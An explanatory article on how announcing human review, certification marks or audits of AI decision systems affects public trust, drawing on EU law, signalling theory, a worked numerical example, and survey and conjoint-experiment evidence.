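# Whether visible human oversight raises or lowers public trust in AI

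## What do researchers mean by visible oversight and by trust in AI?

Visible oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any check on an AI system that the people affected can see or learn about. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people. Some announce that staff review the results, that an outside body has certified the system, or that auditors have examined it. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to test whether such announcements make people trust AI more. Their results conflict, partly because different studies have used "oversight" and "trust" to mean different things.

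Kim applies online for a home loan, and an AI system evaluates the application and rejects it. The bank's letter to Kim might not mention oversight, or it might say that a loan officer reviewed the decision, carry a certification body's seal, or link to a published audit of the system. Kim's finances and the refusal are the same in all four cases. Kim is an invented applicant in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), which told participants about the refusal and varied, among other things, whether a bank employee had a part in it.

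The loan officer is an example of human review. A certification mark is a seal or label showing that a body has checked a system against a standard. An audit is an examination of a system, and it is disclosed if its existence or findings are public. Only the loan officer has looked at Kim's file. The seal and the audit concern the system as a whole, which can meet a standard and still make the wrong decision about Kim. An audit report may also include faults, while a seal shows little more than that the system passed.

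### What the human reviewer does

A fully automated decision takes effect without a person reviewing it. In a hybrid decision, a person and an AI system decide together, and how they divide the work varies a good deal. For example, "a loan officer reviewed the decision" could describe several different tasks.

The officer might make the decision personally, treating the system's score as advice. Or the system might decide every application, with the officer approving or stopping each decision. A cheaper arrangement, used in the Kim experiment, sends the officer only the cases where the system's confidence is low. The bank can then truthfully say that staff oversee the process, although nobody has looked at most of the applications. Finally, the officer might hear appeals. In the Kim experiment, the person hearing the appeal had taken no part in the original refusal and made a new decision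 from the same information. Strictly speaking, this officer is not a human in the loop, because that term refers to someone who reviews or decides on an AI's output before it takes effect, and an appeal comes after the refusal.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) distinguish advisory control, where a person weighs the system's output, from supervisory control, where a person watches over the system's decisions. They note that the few earlier experiments comparing hybrid with fully automated decisions had mixed the two. One had a person supervise every decision, another had a person supervise only the low-confidence cases, and a third used advisory control. Any disagreement among those experiments about "human involvement" may therefore reflect the different roles people had.

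### Why organisations make oversight visible

The law requires some of this oversight. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, Article 22(3) entitles that person to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. As Yurrita and colleagues explain, the human who intervenes must have the competence and authority to change the output, so a clerk who merely forwards the refusal would not meet the requirement. Kim has to invoke these rights, and can do so only after learning of them, which is one reason for a bank to mention human review in its letter.

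The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their negotiating position on the package in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 stands until those talks produce a new law.

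The EU's AI Act adds a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) from the trade association Leaseurope, so Kim's bank would come under the duty. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Article 14 does not specify which of the jobs above the overseer does, and it does not require anyone to tell Kim that an overseer exists.

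That duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays to the technical standards that companies need to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Outside the EU, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce less specific requirements for human involvement, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

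### What the studies measure

Suppose researchers now show the four letters to several hundred people. They could ask about at least four things.

Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the decision-maker. Researchers commonly split it into ability (whether the decision-maker can assess a loan competently), benevolence (whether it means well by applicants) and integrity (whether it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles). Trust is the respondent's own attitude, a willingness to depend on something at the risk of harm. Kim may think the bank's system is competent and still be unwilling to depend on it when a house is at stake. Studies usually measure both by questionnaire, and many do not distinguish between them.

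Procedural fairness is how fair people judge the process to be, apart from its outcome. A widely used seven-item scale, which the Kim experiment adapted, covers whether applicants can express their views, whether they can influence the outcome, and whether the process is consistent, free of bias, accurate, open to correction and ethical. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people find decisions by algorithms. Seven used only a single question such as "how fair was this?", sixteen adapted scales built for human decision-makers, and three inferred fairness from which system people preferred. The review found no validated scale made for algorithms.

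Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, delegating a task or investing money. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that trust questionnaires are a poor guide to reliance. People sometimes have to use a system they distrust, and they sometimes trust one simply because it agrees with them.

These measures probably won't always move together. A loan officer may make a process look easier to correct but less consistent, and averaging the seven fairness items can hide these opposite changes. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment in which American and German participants rated algorithms higher on consistency and human decision-makers higher on personableness. Studies also disagree about the link between fairness and trust. One of the reviewed studies found no correlation, while several by another research group found that perceived fairness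 raised trust in an algorithm's recommendations.

Reliance is also harder to measure for someone like Kim, who receives a decision, than for a doctor, who can accept or reject an AI's advice case by case. An unhappy applicant can try another bank, but a person dealing with a tax office or a benefits agency has nowhere else to go, so continued use of a public service is almost no evidence of trust in it. For people in Kim's position, the relevant behaviour is more likely to be complaining, appealing, leaving or suing, and experiments measure intentions to do these things more often than the actions. Most of the evidence on people subject to decisions therefore concerns attitudes, while evidence on reliance comes mainly from people who use AI as an adviser.

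Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so more trust is not always better. The corresponding idea for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. If an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100, someone who always follows it scores 80% but over-relies on it in the 20 cases where it is wrong. Someone who rejects correct advice under-relies. A certification mark that persuades people to stop checking can raise both trust and reliance while leaving their decisions no better, or worse.

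### What people are trusting

The letter to Kim mentions or implies an AI system, a bank that chose to use it, and perhaps a loan officer, a certifier or an auditor. Kim can trust any of these without trusting the rest. For example, a longtime customer may trust the bank but have no opinion of its software. Another customer may trust the software but suspect that the loan officer, who works for the bank, will approve its decisions without checking them.

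Researchers have to choose which of these objects a questionnaire asks about, and the choice affects what the result means. Yurrita and colleagues asked about the ability, benevolence and integrity of the whole decision-making unit, which in the hybrid condition meant the person and the AI system together. A higher score for that unit could reflect a high opinion of the person rather than a better opinion of the AI, which participants were not asked to rate separately.

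The distinction helps researchers tell a reassurance effect from an alarm effect. Trust rises in a reassurance effect because people expect the oversight to catch or prevent errors, and falls in an alarm effect because they take the oversight as evidence that the system needs watching. The same letter can produce both effects in one reader. Kim may trust the process more because an officer is there and trust the software less for the same reason, and a single question about "the decision" would not separate the two.

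Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in software. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas something we only rely on can disappoint us but not betray us. On that view, people trust the bank or the loan officer and rely on the software. The experiments mostly use "trust" in its everyday sense, and so do the following sections.

### Compared with what?

Researchers measure the effect of oversight by comparing two conditions, and the result can depend on which two they choose. The obvious comparison is between a hybrid decision and a fully automated one. But for a bank that might replace its loan officers with AI, the relevant comparison is with a decision made by a person alone. Starke and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, yet people still rated purely human decisions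 higher. A headline could accurately report either that oversight works or that people reject AI even with oversight.

People do not always consider human decisions fairer than algorithmic ones. Starke and colleagues found fourteen studies comparing the perceived fairness of the two, with mixed results. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to make the fairer decision, while 33% expected a human to. Adding a human reviewer may therefore affect trust differently when people already consider the system more impartial than the reviewer than when they fear the system.

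The condition without oversight needs the same care. The first letter to Kim doesn't mention oversight, so a reader might assume that a person was involved. Participants without human review in the Kim experiment could not assume this, because they read that the process was fully automated. If reading this lowers trust, the hybrid version will be trusted more by comparison, even if mentioning a loan officer has no effect compared with not mentioning oversight at all.

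Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read randomly varied descriptions of a case and then rate it. Because each person's version is chosen at random, a difference in average ratings can be attributed to the wording rather than to differences between the groups of readers. The weakness is that the case is imaginary. People judge algorithms more favourably when the outcome benefits them, so people who only read about a refusal may give different ratings from people who were refused themselves.

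A conjoint experiment varies several features at once and usually asks people to choose between two descriptions. One system might have human review, 90% accuracy and a two-day wait, while the other has a certification mark, 95% accuracy and an instant answer. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much each feature affects the choice on average. If people chose systems with human review 58% of the time and systems without it 42% of the time, review would raise a system's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over the other features in the design. That figure would depend on the alternatives offered, and it would measure preference between systems rather than how much people trust the one they choose.

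Showing people several versions can also make them respond to a difference they would not otherwise have noticed. In a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues, people who saw several styles of explanation for an algorithm's decision rated the style that cited a similar past case as less fair than the others. People who saw only one style gave similar ratings whichever it was. Nagtegaal's 2021 experiments are closer to oversight. Yurrita and colleagues report that people in those experiments preferred hybrid decisions to human ones for complex tasks when they saw both options, but not when each person saw only one. Readers comparing two letters notice the loan officer because that is what differs between them. Someone reading a single letter may overlook the officer and focus on the refusal. That reader is in Kim's position, while someone comparing letters is closer to a customer choosing between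 banks or a voter weighing rival policies.

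## Why might the same oversight reassure some people and alarm others?

Suppose the bank tells Kim that a loan officer reviewed the refusal. This could reassure Kim because the officer had a chance to catch any mistakes the system made, such as misreading a payslip or confusing two applicants with the same name.

The review also gives Kim someone to hold responsible. An officer who may later have to justify a refusal has a reason to consider it carefully. Certifiers can put similar pressure on the whole bank. *A Design Theory for Certification Presentations* (Lins, Becker and colleagues, accepted in 2022) describes them as independent bodies that can deter or punish misconduct by a system's owner.

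Unlike a certification mark, human review can also take into account circumstances that the system doesn't. If Kim's income dropped last year because of parental leave, a system trained on repayment records might treat the drop like any other, but an officer could ask about it.

But Kim could also wonder why the bank pays someone to check a system that works. Unlike Kim, the bank has records of how often the system goes wrong, so its decision to review refusals may be evidence that mistakes are common. If they were rare, the officer's time would be better used elsewhere. The bank may also have less worrying reasons, such as how much a home loan matters to the applicant or a policy of reviewing all new software this way. Whether the review alarms Kim depends partly on which explanation seems more likely.

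### What people infer from a provider's choices

Economists study this kind of inference in signalling theory, where one side knows less than the other and treats the other's choices as evidence. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains the theory. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality, and owners of good cars may refuse to sell at that price. The prizewinner Michael Spence showed that the informed side can sometimes solve the problem by doing something visible that takes money or effort. This works only if the action is sufficiently harder or more expensive for people offering low quality than for people offering high quality.

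Spence's example was education. In his model, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but productive workers find it easier to acquire. Employers expect educated applicants to be productive and pay them more. The higher wage is worth the effort of studying only for productive workers, so the employers' expectation is correct.

A certification mark can also help people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones if an unreliable system would need expensive repairs to pass. Charging a fee for certification is not enough, because good and bad providers both pay it. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) discusses what happens when the checks are weak. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, let more than 1,000 sites display its seal without adequately checking them, so visitors to those sites could infer little from it. The US Federal Trade Commission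 fined the company $200,000.

Human review may instead suggest that a system is bad, because a bank with a bad system has more errors to catch and so gains more from hiring a reviewer. The closest formal model comes from research on motivation at work. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) consider a manager who knows something that a worker doesn't, such as how difficult a task is or how well suited the worker is to it. The manager chooses whether to delegate, monitor or offer a bonus, and the worker tries to infer from that choice what the manager knows. If managers gain most by delegating to able people, workers will take delegation as a sign that the manager trusts their ability and close monitoring as a sign that the manager doubts it.

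Bénabou and Tirole identify two conditions for such a policy to backfire, which they state for rewards. The manager must know something the worker doesn't, and must be more inclined to offer the reward when the worker has limited ability or the task is unattractive. Without the second condition, which they call a sorting condition, the reward encourages the worker instead.

Both conditions apply to Kim's bank. If Kim thinks the bank is as uncertain about its new system as everyone else, a review looks like ordinary caution. If Kim thinks careful banks with good systems are the ones that hire reviewers, a review suggests that the system is good. The analogy holds only for what people infer from oversight, because a worker who feels distrusted may also stop trying, which software does not do.

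### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 700 of 1,000 AI systems are reliable and make errors in 2% of cases, while the other 300 are unreliable and make errors in 20%. Someone who knows only this and is about to encounter one of the systems, without considering whether it has a reviewer, should expect an error rate of 7.4%, the average across all 1,000.

Now suppose that providers use oversight for 50% of the reliable systems and 90% of the unreliable ones. Then 350 reliable and 270 unreliable systems have oversight, or 620 in total. A person who learns that a system has oversight should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is reliable from 0.70 to 350/620, or about 0.56. The expected error rate rises to 9.8%, so alarm is a reasonable response to the evidence in this case.

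The oversight also corrects errors. If it catches half of them, the error rate in the final decisions falls to 4.9%. That is below the 7.4% the person expected at the start, so trust in the decisions should rise even though trust in the software should fall.

The result changes if people also draw conclusions when a provider doesn't mention oversight. Of the 380 systems without oversight, 350 are reliable and 30 are not. Someone who assumes the provider saw no need for oversight should expect an error rate of 3.4% from such a system, so the overseen system, at 4.9%, looks worse.

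| What the person believes | Chance the system is reliable | Expected errors before review | Expected errors in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no information about oversight | 0.70 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| The provider chose oversight | 0.56 | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| The provider saw no need for oversight | 0.92 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The law requires oversight of every system | 0.70 | 7.4% | 3.7% |

In general, let *e* be the error rate a person expects from an overseen system before review, *c* the share of errors that the oversight catches, and *b* the error rate the person expects from whatever the system is being compared with. Trust should rise when *e*(1 − *c*) < *b*, or equivalently when *c* > 1 − *b*/*e*. With these numbers, oversight has to catch about 25% of errors to look better than a system about which the person has no information, and about 65% to look better than a system whose silence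 the person finds reassuring. A reviewer who catches half of the errors would therefore reassure someone making the first comparison and alarm someone making the second.

The result depends heavily on the sorting condition. With a demanding certification mark, the percentages might be reversed, so that 90% of reliable systems and 50% of unreliable ones have the oversight. The chance that a marked system is reliable would then rise to 0.81, and the expected error rate would fall to 5.5%, even before counting any errors the certifier catches. Such a mark would deserve some trust simply because reliable systems are more likely to apply for it and pass.

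This arithmetic reduces trust to the expected error rate. It leaves out accountability and people's wish to have their circumstances considered, both of which may make them value a reviewer who catches very few errors. It also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they do, *c* has to be the number of errors caught minus the number introduced, divided by the number of errors the system originally made.

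### What people believe about the overseer

Kim cannot observe how many errors the officer catches, so the effect depends on Kim's estimate. A reader who imagines an experienced officer reopening the file should respond differently to the same letter than one who imagines a clerk clicking "approve" all day. The second reader may put *c* close to zero, so the letter gives that reader bad news about the software and little to offset it.

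This scepticism has some basis. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Even someone with access to the bank's files might not be able to tell how carefully the reviewer had checked the output. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out about AI systems that do scientific research, nobody can tell a considered approval from a rubber stamp if the record shows only whether the reviewer accepted the output.

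People who doubt an overseer may also doubt whoever chose it. In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues studied scepticism towards web seals, the certification marks that websites display. Participants became sceptical when they thought a seal was unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. The sceptics were more likely to suspect the provider of trying to manipulate them, mistrusted it more and felt less protected. The worked example cannot produce this result, because the worst an overseer can do there is catch nothing, but in practice people may trust a bank that displays a dubious seal less than its software deserves.

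### Prior trust and the meaning of silence

People who already trust a system have less to gain from oversight. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, someone who thinks the system is 95% likely to be reliable expects oversight to lower the error rate from 2.9% to 1.8%. Someone who thinks it is 30% likely to be reliable expects a drop from 14.6% to 8.3%. The second person has far more reason to welcome the review, as long as they don't also doubt the reviewer.

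The alarm effect follows a different pattern, because evidence changes the minds of undecided people most. For an overseen system to look better than a reassuringly silent one, oversight must catch about 65% of errors for a reader who starts at 0.70, compared with 39% for a reader at 0.95 and 53% for a reader at 0.30. A person who is certain about the system, in either direction, learns nothing about it from the provider's choice and should be glad that someone is catching errors.

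Much also depends on what people assume when a provider doesn't mention oversight. They might think the system needed no checking, that nobody bothered to check it, or that someone checks it behind the scenes. In the worked example, a person who knows how often providers use oversight, but thinks they may not announce it, should expect 4.35% of final decisions to be wrong. Learning that a particular system has oversight raises the expected error rate to 4.9%, so the announcement is slightly bad news even for someone who has drawn no conclusion from silence.

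Spence's model suggests that the meaning of a missing signal can change over time. In a second possible outcome, employers do not regard education as evidence of productivity, so they offer everyone the same wage. Nobody then has a reason to study, and employers again have no cause to change their minds. By the same logic, people who have never heard of certification marks for AI will learn nothing from a missing one. If most good providers later carry a mark, its absence becomes suspicious. Identical experiments from 2020 and 2026 could therefore give different results that are both correct.

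### Compulsory oversight

If the law requires oversight of every system, people can't learn anything about a particular system from seeing that it has oversight. The chance that the system is reliable stays at 0.70, and the expected error rate before review stays at 7.4%. Catching half the errors lowers that rate to 3.7%. Any reviewer who catches more errors than they cause should raise trust, but only if people know that the oversight is compulsory. If a bank writes "a loan officer reviewed your application" without mentioning the law, Kim may suppose that the bank was worried.

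Someone who learns that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems may also think less of all such systems. In the worked example, this loss of confidence would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of oversight. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, people would expect more errors than they did at the start only if their estimate of the chance that a system is reliable fell from 0.70 to below about 0.29.

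Vermont's labeling law for genetically engineered food offers a parallel from outside AI. From July 2016, producers had to disclose on the label that they had used genetic engineering. Critics feared that shoppers would take the label as a warning, while supporters thought it would give shoppers a sense of control. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) used 7,871 survey responses to compare the change in attitudes in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country, and estimated that the labels reduced opposition to the food by 19%.

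That estimate allows for the possibility that attitudes in Vermont and elsewhere were already changing differently before the law, and a simpler comparison gives a drop about half as large. The survey questions also differed, with Vermonters asked whether they supported the technology and other Americans whether it worried them as a health hazard. Sales of the labelled foods nevertheless fell by 5.9% in an analysis of Vermont data reported in *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases* (Bohn, 2022). Both findings could be true, since shoppers may become less hostile to a technology and still choose an unlabelled product. The labels disclosed an ingredient, not whether anyone had checked the food, so they are better evidence on compulsory disclosure in general than on oversight.

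### The trust tipping point

Unlike the reader described so far, real people often stop well before they have weighed every piece of evidence. *Two Worlds of Trust for Potential E-Commerce Users* starts from the idea that distrust takes mental effort. Once new visitors decide that a website is trustworthy enough, they stop thinking about trust and consider other things, such as whether the site is useful or attractive. Data from 314 student users supported the idea that people's intention to return forms differently above and below this threshold, the trust tipping point.

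*Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point* (Adam, Niehage and colleagues, 2020) uses the idea of a tipping point to explain why web seals sometimes fail. In a randomised online experiment with 240 people, a seal made a website seem significantly more trustworthy only if the site fell below the tipping point without it. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a study combining an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Certifications did not make visitors more likely to register on a site that was already above the tipping point.

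The worked example also implies that marks do less for trusted systems, but the benefit shrinks gradually and never disappears. If there were a tipping point, people above it would ignore the mark altogether. The experiments do not clearly separate the two explanations, because a small benefit is hard to detect with a few hundred participants and people who already rate a site highly have little room to raise their rating.

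Researchers also disagree about what happens when trust is very low. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the tipping point to AI and describes a single threshold, below which labels can increase trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes labels as most effective for moderately trustworthy systems and weaker at both extremes. People who deeply distrust an AI system have the most to gain from a credible check, which favours the single threshold. But if they distrust the certifier as much as the system, a label won't help them, and the second account would be more accurate.

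### Quick and careful reading

People also differ in how much thought they give to a mark or a line about human review. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from psychology, people examine a message's arguments when they have the time, ability and motivation, and otherwise rely on simple cues, such as a familiar logo. The same person will probably read a letter about a home loan more carefully than a notice on a shopping site.

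Lins and colleagues tested this distinction for their theory of certification design. They showed 293 people the website of a fictional cloud storage service. One group saw only the website, another saw it with a well-known security company's seal, and a third saw the seal together with a text about the certifier, its checks and the protections it had confirmed. The seal alone made no significant difference to trust, but the seal with the text increased it compared with either other version.

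In a further group of 100 people, only 65% noticed the seal. But pointing it out to them had no effect either, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The text may have worked because it gave people a basis for estimating how thorough the checks were (*c* in the worked example). Since no group saw the text without the seal, the experiment can't show whether the seal contributed anything.

More rigorous evidence that an AI system is trustworthy does not necessarily increase people's trust in it. Tausch and colleagues note that a mathematical proof of how a system behaves should be the most useful sign of trustworthiness, yet most users understand the proof no better than they understand the system. In their experiment with 520 people, a proof and a certificate each had almost no effect on trust.

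Quick readers probably associate "checked by a person" with safety. Readers are alarmed in the way the worked example describes only if they ask why the provider thought checking was necessary. That makes alarm more likely among people who read carefully, know something about AI, or have just compared an overseen system with one that doesn't mention oversight. A badly worded notice, such as "Our staff monitor this system for errors", could still alarm a hurried reader by mentioning errors they hadn't thought of.

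## Do people say they want human oversight, and how much weight do they give it?

Most people tell pollsters that they want humans to oversee AI. Some of the newest figures come from a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). Pew asked whether people were open to AI doing eight health care tasks, either alone or with a human making the final review. For translation, 52% were open to AI with human review, 26% were open to AI alone, and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% were open to AI alone, and 46% wanted no AI.

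Human review doesn't persuade everyone to accept AI. At most 49% of respondents accepted AI in insurance decisions on condition that a person reviewed them, and that figure includes anyone who was unsure. About as many rejected the AI outright.

The pattern is similar for decisions like the one on Kim's loan. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 US adults about decisions on jobs, loans, university places, parole and who gets a medical procedure first. Fewer than one in ten would let AI settle such a decision unsupervised, and between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all, even with human review. The survey used an online sample balanced by quotas, which is less reliable than Pew's random sampling of addresses, but the two surveys found similar patterns.

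People also want to be able to reach a human. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). This is different from wanting a human to review decisions. A benefits office could have staff check every decision but give claimants nobody to talk to, or it could run a helpline whose staff can't change decisions.

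Pew's respondents could compare AI alone with AI under review, which may have exaggerated the reviewer's importance. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), a UK survey of 8,000 members of the public conducted between July and October 2025, avoided this problem by showing each respondent only one version. Half read that health care staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half read that nobody intended to check them. Support was substantially higher among those told that staff would check, especially for diagnosis and treatment. In that group, 50% were happy for the National Health Service (NHS) to use AI to choose a medicine or course of treatment for them, and 35% were not. The gap in support between the two versions had narrowed slightly since 2024.

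This is better evidence than a simple poll, because each person saw only one version. But as in the Kim experiment, some of the gap may come from telling people that nobody will check. A hospital that says nothing about checking might therefore gain less by mentioning it than the gap suggests.

### Agreement is cheap

The broadest support for oversight comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Among respondents, 84% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people could correct, override or challenge its output. The figure was 83% if the system followed international standards and 74% if an independent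 third party provided assurance.

We can't learn much from these answers about how people rank the safeguards. Seven of the eight assurances each drew agreement from 82% to 86% of respondents, and training an organisation's employees drew the same percentage as letting a human override the system. People seem to have endorsed safeguards in general, and they had little reason not to, since nobody asked them to accept a slower decision, a higher price or a reviewer's mistakes in return. The figures also include people who only "somewhat" agreed.

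The wording "more willing" is also easy to agree with. Someone who would never let an AI system handle a loan application, even with a human override, can honestly agree if the override would make them very slightly less opposed. This helps explain how 83% could say assurances would make them more willing to trust AI in a study where more than half were unwilling to trust it.

Respondents also had to predict their own reactions, and people may be bad at this. 74% expected independent assurance to make them more willing to trust AI. But in Tausch and colleagues' experiment on AI financial advice, people who saw a certificate trusted the system about as much as people who didn't. The samples and questions differ, so the experiment doesn't directly test the respondents' predictions, but it is a reason not to treat the 74% as a forecast of how a certification mark would affect trust.

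In some polls, people had to weigh oversight against speed. The Health Foundation asked which mattered more when using AI in health care, and 70% chose having a human check an AI tool's outputs over getting test results as quickly as possible. Only 55% chose always getting health advice from a person over getting it as quickly as possible, so the public may care more about checking than about human contact. In a survey by King's Health Partners (2026), 76% wanted official approval and regulation of AI tools used in patient care even if this slowed their adoption, while 17% preferred to let doctors choose the tools.

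But none of these questions specified how long the delay would be. Someone might gladly wait an extra day for a radiologist to check a scan but object to waiting six weeks. The 70% figure shows which consideration sounds more important to people, but not how long they would wait.

### Wanting a safeguard without trusting the system

People can accept AI because it is supervised, even if they don't trust the AI itself. In the Health Foundation survey, 50% were happy for AI to choose their treatment if staff checked the decision, but only 32% agreed that AI is safe to use for patient care and only 29% that AI systems will make the right decisions about it. Many others had no firm view on those two statements, so the gap only roughly indicates how many people welcome a checked system without believing that the AI is safe.

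If people want oversight because they are worried about AI, demand for it should rise as they become more worried, and there is some evidence that it does. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed twice, the share of people who would be more likely to trust AI with assurances in place rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. The perceived risks of AI rose over the same period, and the researchers connect the two changes. The higher share therefore reflects a greater need for reassurance rather than a public that is easier to reassure.

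Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar link among 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Those who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly associated with support for regulation, so that support doesn't simply reflect distrust of the companies that make AI. The Rutgers survey also found that Republicans had become more confident than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 44%, yet 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, close to the 62% of Democrats who did. Many people apparently want oversight of technology they have confidence in, as they do with aircraft.

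People who are satisfied with existing safeguards, by contrast, tend to trust AI more. In a statistical model built by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, the strongest predictor of trust by far combined two beliefs: that current laws and safeguards are adequate, and that companies, governments and other institutions will develop and use AI in the public's interest. Good safeguards may produce trust, or people who already trust AI may assume that the safeguards are adequate. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. The second is plausible because 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their own country.

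The organisation announcing the oversight also matters, since it is often the one that built or uses the system. In advanced economies, 64% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, compared with 60% for commercial organisations such as banks and retailers, and at least 78% for universities and health care organisations. Confidence in technology companies was higher in emerging economies, at 84%. Newer American figures are less favourable to AI companies. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how those companies handle AI in health care, compared with 25% for doctors.

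In a rich country, therefore, about 40% of the people Kim's bank is asking to trust it have low confidence in organisations like it. These customers may want human review the most and be the least likely to believe the bank when it promises to provide it.

### Making people choose

To learn how much weight people give to oversight, researchers have to make them give something up for it, as conjoint experiments do.

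*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used this method in the UK. It described AI systems for processing applications for immigration visas and parking permits. The systems varied in their level of human involvement, accuracy, cost, transparency, data sharing, private company involvement and whether applicants could appeal.

More human involvement tended to make a system more acceptable, but cost and accuracy affected people's choices more. Involvement had less influence on how fair people thought the process was. People disliked an inaccurate or expensive system about as much when a human was involved as when one wasn't. For parking permits, they preferred limited human input to a system that left officials a lot of discretion. This makes sense if a permit depends on a few simple facts, because an official's discretion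 would then add little except possible delay or favouritism.

Discussion groups have produced a similar ranking. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, combined polling with workshops in which members of the UK public discussed the subject at length. The 78 workshop participants ranked accuracy highest and generally expected AI tools to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, particularly for riskier uses such as diagnosis. The group was too small to represent the UK public, but its members had more time to think than poll respondents do.

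In a newer conjoint experiment, people gave human involvement much more weight. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through an online platform. Each person compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The AI either decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed. The researchers also randomly varied four other features, including the right to an appeal and an independent audit for bias.

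| Change to the hiring system | Increase in its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those the AI passed, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
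| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The job seekers valued having a human involved in the decision about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 of every 100 qualified applicants. They valued a disclosed audit least, perhaps because it does nothing for an applicant who has just been rejected. They learned only whether an audit was available, so conjoint studies of certification design, which vary the auditor and what it publishes, are a better guide to the value of a good audit.

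These results don't necessarily contradict those of Horvath and colleagues. The weight of any feature in a conjoint experiment depends on the range the researchers choose for the others. Accuracy would have looked trivial next to human involvement if wrongful rejections had varied only between 12% and 10%, and it would probably have looked far more important if they had varied between 60% and 10%. The human's role was also different. Wang and colleagues' applicants chose whether a human would make the decision, which is a bigger change than having someone supervise a machine. A rejected job application can also hurt much more than a rejected parking permit.

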